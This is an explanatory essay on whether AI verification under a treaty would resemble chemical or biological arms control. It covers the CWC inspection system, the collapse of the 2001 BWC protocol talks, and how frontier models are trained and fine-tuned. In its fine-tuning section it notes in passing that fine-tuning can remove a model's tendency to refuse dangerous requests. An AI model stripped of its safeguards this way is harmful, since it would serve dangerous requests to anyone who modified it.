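# Is AI development more like biology or chemistry for arms-control inspectors?

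## What inspectors have to establish, and the terms used

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) ban weapons that a state can develop under cover of ordinary industry and medicine. The CWC has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, sends inspectors into chemical plants to check that member states comply. The BWC dates from 1972 and has no inspectorate; an attempt to create one failed in 2001. Both fields are dual use: the same knowledge and equipment serve permitted purposes, civilian or defensive, and prohibited ones. A fermentation tank can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen for a weapon, and a pesticide plant can, with some changes, make nerve agent.

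Artificial intelligence is dual use in the same sense, and any treaty that limited its most powerful forms would have to settle how the parties check on one another. One view is that, for inspectors, some AI development resembles chemistry and some resembles biology. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a large installation full of specialised hardware, which inspectors could perhaps find and examine much as they do chemical plants. Modifying an existing model takes far less, and may be as hard to check as work in a biological laboratory. How accurate these comparisons are depends on what inspectors need to establish.

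### Two tasks and two errors

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement, so that violations are likely to be detected in time. The other parties must learn of a serious violation early enough to respond to it, and they will want to be more certain of catching more dangerous violations, according to the standard in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

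An inspector usually starts from a declaration, a state's formal list of the sites and activities it must report. Checking the declaration for correctness means visiting the listed sites to see whether the equipment, quantities and records match it. Checking it for completeness means finding out what the state left off. The difference mattered in Iraq, where in 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs, uncovered a covert weapons programme. In 1995 the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should cover completeness as well as correctness, according to a US Department of Energy chronology of both events (2021). The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities*, a public account of the agency's work, describes both tasks. Inspectors ask whether a state has declared and accounted for all its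 nuclear material, and whether it is carrying on undeclared nuclear activities.

Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that it is correct. A declaration gives inspectors a finite list to work through, whereas an undeclared site could be anywhere in the country, and a search that finds nothing shows only that there was nothing where they looked. The IAEA has conceded that it cannot deal with this problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, but a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

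Inspectors can also err by missing a violation or by accusing a state that has done nothing wrong. UNIDIR warns of governments that cheat and then use the inspections to claim they have complied. Honest governments want inspections to dispel unfounded suspicion. False accusations become a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10 of 1,000 declared plants do illicit work, and that a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 5 percent of the others. The test would flag nearly 60 plants, of which only 9 do illicit work.

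Dual use makes both errors more likely. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) concluded that some violations involving dual-use items may escape detection or be impossible to confirm as illicit. An inspector can find the right tank and still have no way to tell what it is for.

UNIDIR points out that even an imperfect verification system deters violations to some extent, because a would-be violator can never be certain of escaping notice, and that it deters more when several sources of information overlap. States also limit the access they demand, since they generally have to grant other countries equal access to their own sites.

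### Routine visits and challenges

Most of the terms come from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to inspection guidance from DESNZ, the British energy ministry, the United Kingdom submits detailed declarations every year on plant sites that work with certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits a number of sites around the world to check such declarations first hand. These visits are called routine inspections. The OPCW schedules them or picks the sites at random, without any accusation of wrongdoing.

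A member state that believes another is violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any location in the suspected state, according to the American Chemical Society. The site need not appear in any declaration, which is why the Center for Nonproliferation Studies treats the right of challenge as the complement to routine visits. Routine inspections mostly test whether declarations are correct, while challenge inspections test whether they are complete. Only specially designated inspectors may carry out a challenge inspection. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's director-general selects candidates from the routine inspection staff.

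Inspectors inside a factory or military base may see secrets unrelated to the treaty. Managed access refers to rules that let the inspected party shield those secrets while the inspectors check compliance.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. During training, a computer feeds the model pieces of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of word fragments, called tokens. Developers then train the model further, on worked examples and on tasks whose results they can score, until it is useful as an assistant or a programmer.

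The work runs on AI chips, processors specialised for training and running such models. Developers install them by the thousand in data centers, with power and cooling to match, and wire them together so that they can all work on one model. Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. For the main phase of training, a common rule of thumb is

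C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second gets through 4.3 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so ten thousand such chips would need about 83 days. Frontier training, the large-scale computation that produces a model at or near the best capability of its time, is work of this order or larger.

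Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the 400 billion weights in the example occupy 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Anyone who has the file and enough chips to hold it in memory can run the model. The chips use the weights to compute an answer to a user's question, one token at a time. Serving millions of customers takes many chips, often of the same type used for training, but running a single copy takes few. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models.

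Downstream modification covers any further training or adaptation of a finished model. The most familiar form is fine-tuning, in which a developer resumes training from the finished weights on a much smaller body of new data. Fine-tuning can teach the model a hospital's terminology or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the model's ability is already in the weights, so fine-tuning usually uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. Training, modifying and running a model require similar hardware, but the amounts can differ by many orders of magnitude.

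### Detection against disclosure

Whether states will accept inspections at all depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, offers an explanation based on a trade-off. An agreement must yield enough information to expose violations, but not so much that it reveals a state's other secrets to its rivals. Two properties of a technology affect how severe this trade-off is.

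Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell prohibited or military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military version looks different, whether engineers develop it along a different path, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how long it would take to convert from civilian to military use. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more inspectors have to observe. Satellites and spies are enough to identify a warship that looks nothing like a freighter, but someone has to go inside a weapons plant that looks like any other plant.

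Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines what inspectors can learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector at a nuclear enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft, but one at a civilian drone factory may learn a lot about commercial designs and about military drones that the treaty does not cover. Vaynman and Volpe treat low unit cost as another sign of high integration, because cheap technologies spread, and they rate military and civilian integration separately.

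The two properties together give four combinations:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets since 1970) | Intrusive inspection necessary, but tolerable (nuclear technology) |
| **High integration** | Inspection risky, but less necessary (naval vessels) | "Dead zone": inspection necessary and too revealing (cyber weapons, space technology since 1970) |

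Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. Their fullest illustration of the dead zone is the anti-satellite weapon. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to wreck it, so a ban would have needed close inspection. But satellites had become so important to American forces and businesses that the Reagan administration judged the disclosures from such inspection an unacceptable risk. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to negotiate limits and failed each time.

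A technology's grades can improve or worsen over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both Soviet missiles and space rockets because they used the same boosters and launch facilities, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets stood on well-known pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Better reconnaissance satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles and space rockets had themselves become easier to tell apart.

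They isolate the effect of technology by setting aside the balance of power and domestic politics, and they do not claim that technology settles the matter by itself. All else equal, they expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

### Equal grades for chemistry and biology

Anyone drawing lessons from the two treaties ought to know that the scheme gives modern chemistry and biology the same grades. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe grade chemical technology as having low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration for the whole period from 1850 to 2020. They grade biotechnology the same way from 1953, the year the structure of DNA was discovered.

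The grades are easy to defend. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, and it is hard to tell from outside what a multi-purpose chemical plant is making. Biological weapons work uses the same equipment as the pharmaceutical industry and overlaps heavily with defensive research on disease. Armies that held chemical or biological weapons kept them in specialised units with narrow missions, while the civilian chemical and pharmaceutical industries supply a large part of the economy.

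Biology and chemistry receive identical grades, yet biology falls in the dead zone while chemistry is among the technologies for which states will tolerate intrusive inspection. The difference comes from a further judgement about whether military or civilian integration mattered more to governments. Low military integration made inspections acceptable where governments worried mainly about military secrets, but high civilian integration made them unacceptable where the main worry was commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that military considerations prevailed in chemistry and commercial ones in biology, and they attribute this largely to the state of the two industries.

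Chemical manufacturers did not welcome inspectors at first. But by the 1990s their technology was mature and widespread, so competitors had little to gain from seeing it, and in many countries the companies already reported to domestic regulators and hosted their inspectors. Governments persuaded them to accept inspections. The industry then helped negotiators draft procedures to protect trade secrets, and managed access under the CWC allows the inspected party to lock data in safes and cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology firms, whose research was recent, proprietary and moving fast, had a strong interest in guarding each breakthrough and lobbied against inspections under the BWC.

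This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. A negotiator who had applied the scheme in advance would have given both fields the same grades and had no rule for predicting which would get inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe rate biology's support for their theory as only moderate.

Genetic engineering firms could not have kept inspectors out of the original BWC, because states concluded the treaty in 1972 and the recombinant DNA technique that set off commercial genetic engineering came in 1973. Vaynman and Volpe give mainly other reasons for the omission, though they add that the drafters could already see biotechnology spreading through science and commerce. The negotiators deliberately left verification out because the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspection unacceptably intrusive. The United States had decided to end its own biological weapons programme, saw little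 military value in such weapons, and assumed that Moscow would have little reason to cheat. Moscow nevertheless invested heavily in them. Industry opposition came later, during the attempt to add inspectors to the treaty.

Politics was therefore part of the reason, from the start, that chemistry had inspectors and biology did not. This limits what anyone can infer about AI from the difference. A technology physically just like chemistry might still go uninspected if its developers had new secrets and the influence to protect them.

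The physical differences can still matter, but grades of "high" and "low" are too coarse to reflect most of them. Size, for instance, is only part of one of the four attributes used to judge distinguishability, so a weapon that starts from a flask of living culture and one that needs tonnes of raw material can get the same grade.

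## The Biological Weapons Convention and the failed protocol of 2001

Britain drafted a convention against biological weapons in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union then reworked it between themselves. They dropped every formal provision for verification and presented the other countries with a finished deal, as Tucker recounts in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto an inquiry into itself or an ally. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, describes the arrangement as self-policing, since members had to find evidence of violations themselves.

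The ban's wording adds to the difficulty. Article I outlaws biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it names no specific organisms, so whether a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on what its owner wants it for.

An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions that Moscow was violating the treaty. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. Only a minority submitted their reports regularly.

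### VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group

By 1991 some governments wanted legally binding measures, but the administration of George H. W. Bush refused. According to Tucker, it argued that dual use made violations too hard to recognise, that any inspections states would accept could not find a hidden programme, and that foreign inspectors might spy on American laboratories and companies. It also feared that clean reports would create false confidence. The same administration supported the CWC, whose inspections cannot give certainty either.

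As a compromise, the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the technical side of possible measures. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. They considered site visits and remote measures, such as monitoring scientific publications and exports, and concluded that some combinations would strengthen the convention. Tucker thinks it significant that they wrote "would" rather than "might". Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive. Both descriptions are fair, because a measure can strengthen a treaty without catching violators at any particular rate, and the American sceptics cared about the rate.

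The Clinton administration shared the doubts about verification but decided that a weaker agreement could still deter some cheating. In September 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all BWC members, to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. Its mandate called for reliable measures that would apply to all relevant facilities while being as non-intrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The negotiators avoided the word "verification" at Washington's insistence.

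The group began work in 1995, and from 1997 it negotiated over a "rolling text", a draft that kept the disputed wording in square brackets. By 2001 the draft ran to 343 pages. The group needed consensus to adopt anything, so on 30 March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a "composite text" with his own compromise wording for everything still in dispute. According to the Arms Control Association, the composite text had 210 pages, made up of 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices.

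### What the composite text required

States would have had to declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, but not many others that could in principle contribute to one. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) lists the categories as biodefence, laboratories with high or maximum containment for dangerous organisms, containment facilities for plant diseases, work with listed agents and toxins, and production. Zelicoff, who served on the American delegation until 1999, wrote in *An Impractical Protocol* that sites working with listed agents would have had to describe their equipment and raw materials in detail, down to the growth media. But the text exempted many defence facilities and most pharmaceutical plants, as Rosenberg pointed out in *Allergic Reaction*, and did not require states to include confidential information.

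A new international organisation would have checked the declarations by visiting sites picked at random. No country would have received more than seven of these "transparency visits" a year. Each team would have had at most four members and stayed for no more than two days. It could not have taken samples, and the host would have controlled what it saw. In earlier drafts, the purpose of the visits was to confirm the accuracy of declarations, but the United States had this changed to increasing confidence in their consistency.

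Clarification procedures dealt with declarations that looked wrong or incomplete, including those that seemed to leave out a site. The parties would first exchange letters, then meet if the question remained unresolved, and the process could end with a clarification visit. The host could still refuse entry, but doing so would deepen the suspicion.

The draft protocol provided for investigations of serious accusations, the counterpart of the CWC's challenge inspections. A field investigation would examine an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and a facility investigation would go to a site where a state was allegedly making weapons. Zelicoff objected that a simple majority of the organisation's 51-member executive council could block a request, so 26 governments could protect a suspect. Jez Littlewood, who worked for the secretariat of the talks and later wrote a history of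 them, was more favourable. According to Tucker's summary of the book, Littlewood found the investigation procedures surprisingly strong but the visits and biodefence declarations weak.

### Would it have exposed a violator?

The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001. Over two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text even with changes. He gave several reasons, the first being that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance (*U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, State Department International Information Programs, 2001).

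Mahley based this on a comparison with chemistry. He said the immediate precursors of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, for economic reasons. The precursors are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need recognisable equipment. An inspectorate can list these plants and visit them regularly, and finding an unlisted one is grounds for suspicion. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, and that the number changed all the time. The text would therefore cover an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would take place in countries that were unlikely to be cheating.

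A useful test for any dual-use technology, including AI, follows from this argument: would inspectors who found an undeclared site find it suspicious just because it was undeclared?

Pearson and colleagues answered with much lower numbers, from governments that had surveyed their own laboratories and companies against the proposed criteria for declaration. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom expected tens. Mahley counted the places where weapons work was possible, while the governments counted only those that met the criteria. Both counts can be right, and the difference between them is the number of capable sites a state could leave off its list without breaking any rule.

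Even the declared sites would have received few visits. Pearson and colleagues assumed that there would be 2,500 of them worldwide and that 3.6 percent would receive a random visit each year. That is about 90 visits a year, or one per site every 28 years on average. They replied that Mahley idealised the CWC, which also exempts small producers and plants that could make a listed chemical but do not. For 2000, the OPCW planned to inspect 34 of 429 sites that handled chemicals on the treaty's least restrictive list, and 6 of some 5,500 general organic chemical plants. Pearson and colleagues also disputed that chemical weapons plants are always recognisable, since a state can choose less corrosive production routes or mix two milder ingredients shortly before use.

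A more basic disagreement was over the standard the protocol should meet. Zelicoff says that the American delegation wanted at least a 50 percent chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons, and that no other delegation ever discussed this figure in detail. Rosenberg answered that nobody had promised verification in that sense. She quoted Mahley's September 2000 testimony to Congress that Washington had never expected the protocol to make the BWC verifiable and wanted greater transparency, which could make cheating more complicated.

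Rosenberg's case that transparency could deter cheating drew on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A state that wants biological weapons would ideally hide the work inside a commercial plant, where it has a ready excuse for buying the equipment. If the plant must be declared and may receive visitors, the state has to move the work to a secret site, which costs more and carries its own risks of discovery. This is plausible for a large programme but less so for a small one, since by Ward's account a single room might be enough to produce the few kilograms of agent needed for a devastating attack. A state could also keep starter cultures, hold no stockpile, and take over a legitimate plant when it wanted the weapon. Pearson and colleagues themselves weakened the case for deterrence when they wrote that a state planning to cheat would probably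 stay out of the protocol.

Mahley was right that the protocol would have been unlikely to expose a small hidden programme, but his claim that it would add nothing was weaker. Reporting by BWC members was voluntary and patchy, and they had no agreed way to ask each other about their reports. The protocol would have made declarations compulsory and set up a procedure for asking about them.

### Trial visits

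Several governments had tried out visits, so they had some practical experience to draw on when arguing about them. The American trials took place from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university and medical school laboratories, and biodefence sites. According to Zelicoff, the organisers picked inspectors who knew neither the site nor anyone who worked there, and gave each team the mix of people a real one would need, including industrial microbiologists, specialists in viruses, bacteria and toxins, weapons experts and interpreters. The teams acted out several situations, from routine checks on a declaration to investigations of alleged weapons production or use.

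Only investigations of a specific allegation of use proved reliable enough to confirm a violation or rule one out. The general visits went badly. Inspectors came away from perfectly legal facilities with less confidence in them than before they arrived. Zelicoff gives three causes:

- Legitimate vaccine and drug production has all the hallmarks of weapons production except the last step, when someone fills the munitions.
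- Even small laboratories rarely keep a central record of their organisms and toxins, so their declarations contained mistakes that looked deliberate.
- Laboratories differ widely in how they handle, store and dispose of microbes, which left inspectors without a clear idea of what normal practice was.

If these results are typical, routine visits would have regularly produced false alarms. But the results are hard to weigh because Zelicoff reports neither the number of trials nor how often the inspectors were wrong, and he concedes that the trials were far from exhaustive. He adds that an official at the National Security Council held back the findings until late in the negotiations, and even then the United States shared them only with its Western partners.

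Other countries came to the opposite conclusion. Pearson and colleagues list 11 practice visits that governments reported between 1996 and 2000. Britain and Brazil ran one together at a vaccine and serum plant, and the Nordic countries ran one at a biopharmaceutical plant. Australia, Austria, Germany, Iran and Switzerland held theirs at vaccine, pharmaceutical or industrial sites, and Spain and Australia each held one at a biodefence facility. Rosenberg counts 12 trials and says half of them involved more than one country or had foreign observers. She reports that all 12 found that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the hosts could protect their secrets.

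The hosts in these trials were volunteers, and most of their governments wanted the protocol to succeed. The American organisers had tried harder to reproduce what inspectors would face in an unfamiliar laboratory. Neither Zelicoff nor Rosenberg describes a trial in which the host had hidden illicit work for the visitors to find. The trials therefore give some idea of whether companies could tolerate visits and whether inspectors would suspect innocent hosts, but almost no idea of how often a visit would catch a violator.

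### Biodefence and business secrets

Mahley's second objection concerned the American biodefence programme, the largest that any country in the talks had described. If the declarations covered all of it, he said, the risk to sensitive information would be unbearable. If they left parts of it out, other states could use the same exemptions to hide weapons work. This is the trade-off between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

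But the United States had helped to create the problem. Pearson and colleagues point out that American negotiators had asked for the rule that states would describe only their larger biodefence facilities in detail and simply list the smaller ones, which would not be visited. The text did not require states to reveal their vulnerabilities, and it explicitly protected their right to do defensive research. Other countries with biodefence programmes had not raised comparable alarm. Mahley did not specify which provisions would cause the damage.

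Some of what Mahley may have had in mind came out that September, when the *New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence research. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* describes one project to develop a modified strain of anthrax. The project followed Russia's failure to supply a sample of a strain its own scientists had reportedly made. The Defense Department said it wanted to test its vaccine against the strain. The purpose may well have been defensive, but an outsider who learned of the work without that explanation would have had good reason to worry. The disclosure supports Mahley's claim that secrets were at stake, and also shows why other countries wanted declarations from defence laboratories.

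Mahley's third objection was that visits would expose business secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, he said, and even the ordinary layout of its equipment may be the reason the company is more efficient than its competitors. A company could hide things from visitors, but hiding a great deal would look suspicious, and a rival or a hostile government could then make accusations that were expensive to refute. In a separate briefing, which International Information Programs (2001) also published, an American official spoke of intellectual property problems for the pharmaceutical and biotech industries.

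The danger to confidential information is hard to reconcile with the protocol's proposed terms. Pearson and colleagues expected about four of the seven visits the United States might have received each year to go to industry, while the country's Food and Drug Administration carried out some 22,000 inspections annually. This comparison slightly understates the risk, since an American regulator works under American law and an international team might include a competitor's compatriots. Rosenberg notes, however, that countries importing American medicines already sent their own inspectors. The ban on sampling also met the biotech industry's main concern, which was protecting its proprietary microbial strains. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that companies and the military had not lost secrets through CWC inspections, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection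 in biology.

Each concession to secrecy made the visits less informative. A team that cannot take samples and sees only what the host chooses to show is unlikely to learn much about a dishonest company, even if it is also unlikely to embarrass an honest one. The objection about secrecy was the weakest of Mahley's three main objections, partly because American negotiators had already done so much to satisfy it.

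He also complained about what the Senate would ratify and about countries that wanted to abolish controls on biotechnology exports. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) notes that, on exports, he mostly attacked other delegations' demands and found little fault with the text itself.

### The end of the negotiations

Most countries were unwilling to continue without the United States. They spent the rest of the session on a report about the group's progress, but failed to agree even on that. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, attributes this failure to a dispute over whether the report should blame the United States for the collapse.

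By the time the BWC's review conference opened on 19 November, the United States had suffered the attacks of 11 September and a series of anthrax attacks. On 1 November, President George W. Bush had proposed alternatives to the draft protocol, including national criminal laws against biological weapons work, a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, tighter oversight of dangerous organisms, and a code of ethics for scientists. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reproduces these proposals. According to the Acronym Institute's text of his speech, John Bolton, who led the American delegation, named countries that he said were violating the treaty and dismissed the draft protocol as a flawed mechanism that would never have hampered them.

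On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings in its place. No other country supported the idea, and a European official said it came without warning. The delegates suspended the conference for a year. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* also reports the American account. A State Department official said the conference was already in trouble because Iran and others objected to the American wording on violations, and that other governments had used the proposal as an excuse to blame Washington. When the members met again in November 2002, they settled for annual discussions of voluntary national measures. The Ad Hoc Group has never resumed its work, although nobody formally abolished it.

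### Who was responsible?

Writing shortly before Mahley's speech, when the decision was already widely expected, Rosenberg blamed the new administration's ideology. She thought the administration opposed arms control treaties in general because they limited American freedom of action and could not provide perfect security. She said American officials had first weakened the text, by narrowing the declarations and ruling out samples, and then complained that it was weak. Pearson and colleagues made much the same charge and called the decision a huge mistake.

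Objections from the biotechnology industry helped to shape the protocol's text, but little in this account suggests that they decided the outcome. Rosenberg says that officials encouraged companies to criticise the protocol and then used the criticism to hide their own reasons. In Europe, branches of the same multinational firms had worked with governments that supported the protocol. By the summer of 2001 the trade associations were avoiding a public position.

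Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, traces the failure to the 1994 mandate. To get consensus, Western governments had accepted two items they disliked. Russia had insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms and later proposed quantities of each agent below which a facility would count as compliant. Such a threshold means very little for living organisms, since anyone with a small legal amount can grow more. Ward suspected that Russia wanted to shelter weapons work it had never stopped.

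The other item was trade. Developing countries wanted help with biotechnology, and some of them, led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China, wanted to dismantle the Australia Group, in which mainly Western governments coordinate export controls. Their proposal would have required a government to license an export once the buyer promised to use it peacefully. A panel of experts could have overruled a refusal, and the government might have had to reveal secret intelligence to defend its decision.

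Tóth left most of this out of his text, and those who had advocated it were unhappy. The Acronym Institute reported that Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed the composite text, while China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya were critical. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text, with its disputed passages in brackets. Russia and China also wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Ward concludes that the talks would have failed anyway, or would have produced a protocol that damaged the BWC.

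Littlewood's view lies between these accounts. Tucker reports that Littlewood considered the text less complete than its defenders claimed but stronger than its critics allowed. In July 2001, 28 countries were asking for 87 changes, some of which contradicted each other. These requests make the support of more than 50 countries less impressive, since those countries had endorsed the text as a basis for agreement and not all of them had accepted its contents. Littlewood nevertheless held the United States mainly responsible for the protocol's failure. Several other governments disliked the protocol and were privately relieved when Washington rejected it, but he believed that they could not have blocked it outright if the United States had supported it.

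This last judgement is difficult to test. Under the consensus rule any one of them could have refused, but only openly and with few allies. Ward notes that the CWC negotiations also ended with a chairman's compromise, which dissatisfied countries then accepted in return for late concessions, though he thinks the opposition in 2001 was broader and more intense. The American refusal was enough to end the talks, and nobody can show whether they would have survived without it.

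Verification was technically difficult, and every American administration involved acknowledged this. The United States opposed a protocol in 1991, agreed to negotiate one in 1994 and walked away from the negotiations in 2001. Its position changed because administrations differed in how much uncertainty they would accept in return for a partial check, not because biology became easier and then harder to verify.

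### Talks since 2022

The members tried again at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, where they set up a new working group to strengthen the convention's effectiveness and improve its implementation (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The wording was nearly the same as in the 1994 mandate, but this time the subjects for discussion expressly included verification. By August 2025 the group had a rolling text of its own, and in a session that month it was still going through draft measures on confidence-building and transparency (UN, 2025).

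In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system for it. Such a system might help analysts notice when a country's declarations do not match its purchases or scientific publications. But it would still depend on the information that states supply, and the BWC neither requires declarations of the kind Tóth proposed nor gives inspectors a right to check them on site.

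The working group held its seventh session in Geneva from 8 to 12 December 2025 without finishing its work. Delegations agreed on further changes to a draft decision in the days after the session, and the chair circulated new versions before the eighth session in 2026. According to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, the version sent out the weekend before the eighth session distinguished what delegations had agreed at the seventh session from what they had agreed in informal talks.

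## How the chemical industry is inspected

When Mahley described chemistry as the easier field in 2001, OPCW inspectors had been visiting chemical plants for four years. Thousands of plants could in principle contribute to a weapon. The CWC's negotiators made inspection manageable by ranking chemicals according to their danger and civilian uses, and by setting quantities below which a site need not report.

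### Three lists and everything else

The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria for each. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals could help to make weapons but have some legitimate uses, and companies do not produce them in large commercial quantities. Many are precursors, which manufacturers use up in making other chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. One of them is phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

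A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals (most compounds of carbon are organic). The production threshold is lower for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because the classic nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements.

| Category | Site must report above | Routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
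|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (civilian laboratories) | 100 grams a year | 100 grams | 24 hours | As required |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other production facilities | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

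Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* lists the notice periods and time limits. *15 C.F.R. Part 716*, a regulation from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the Schedule 1 inspection threshold.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the inspection thresholds at ten times the reporting thresholds. A government must declare a site that processes eight tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, but the site will not receive a routine visit. The government need not name a site that processes half a tonne. Britain still counts such small amounts in its national totals. In 2025, 253 organisations sent in figures for these totals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

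The OPCW learns of all these sites from governments, which collect the information from companies. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 member states reported relevant activities for 2024 and that 21 of them missed the deadline. Kuwait's declaration arrived a year late. Governments need legal powers to make companies report, but in November 2025, 62 of the 193 members had no law implementing the treaty or only a partial one, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). States report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals country by country, so the OPCW can partly check the figures by comparing the seller's with the buyer's.

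### A visit to a Schedule 2 plant

Suppose a company turns thiodiglycol into an ingredient for printing ink and uses well over ten tonnes a year. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* calls for a first inspection within a year of the plant's first declaration. On this visit, the inspectors judge the site's risk by considering the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts in store, the plant's capacity, and how easily the owners could convert it to producing toxic chemicals and filling them into containers. They also draft an agreement with the host government on how later inspections will run. The risk affects how often inspectors return, up to twice a year, and the OPCW must choose dates that nobody can predict exactly.

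The host government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant, and its officials accompany the inspectors. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads and escorts the inspections. According to Singapore Customs, Singapore's national authority visits the plant beforehand to help the operator prepare. A company could tidy its records in two days, but it would struggle to remove a production line without leaving traces.

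The plant's managers begin with a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, the process and the safety rules. The tour then follows the chemical through the plant. Inspectors may look at the delivery areas, the pipes, valves and flow meters that feed the reactors, the outside of the reactors, the storage tanks for the product, and the areas for waste and substandard batches. They check whether the equipment fits the declared process. The managers need to explain a pipe that leads somewhere they did not mention, or a ventilation system far better than ink production requires.

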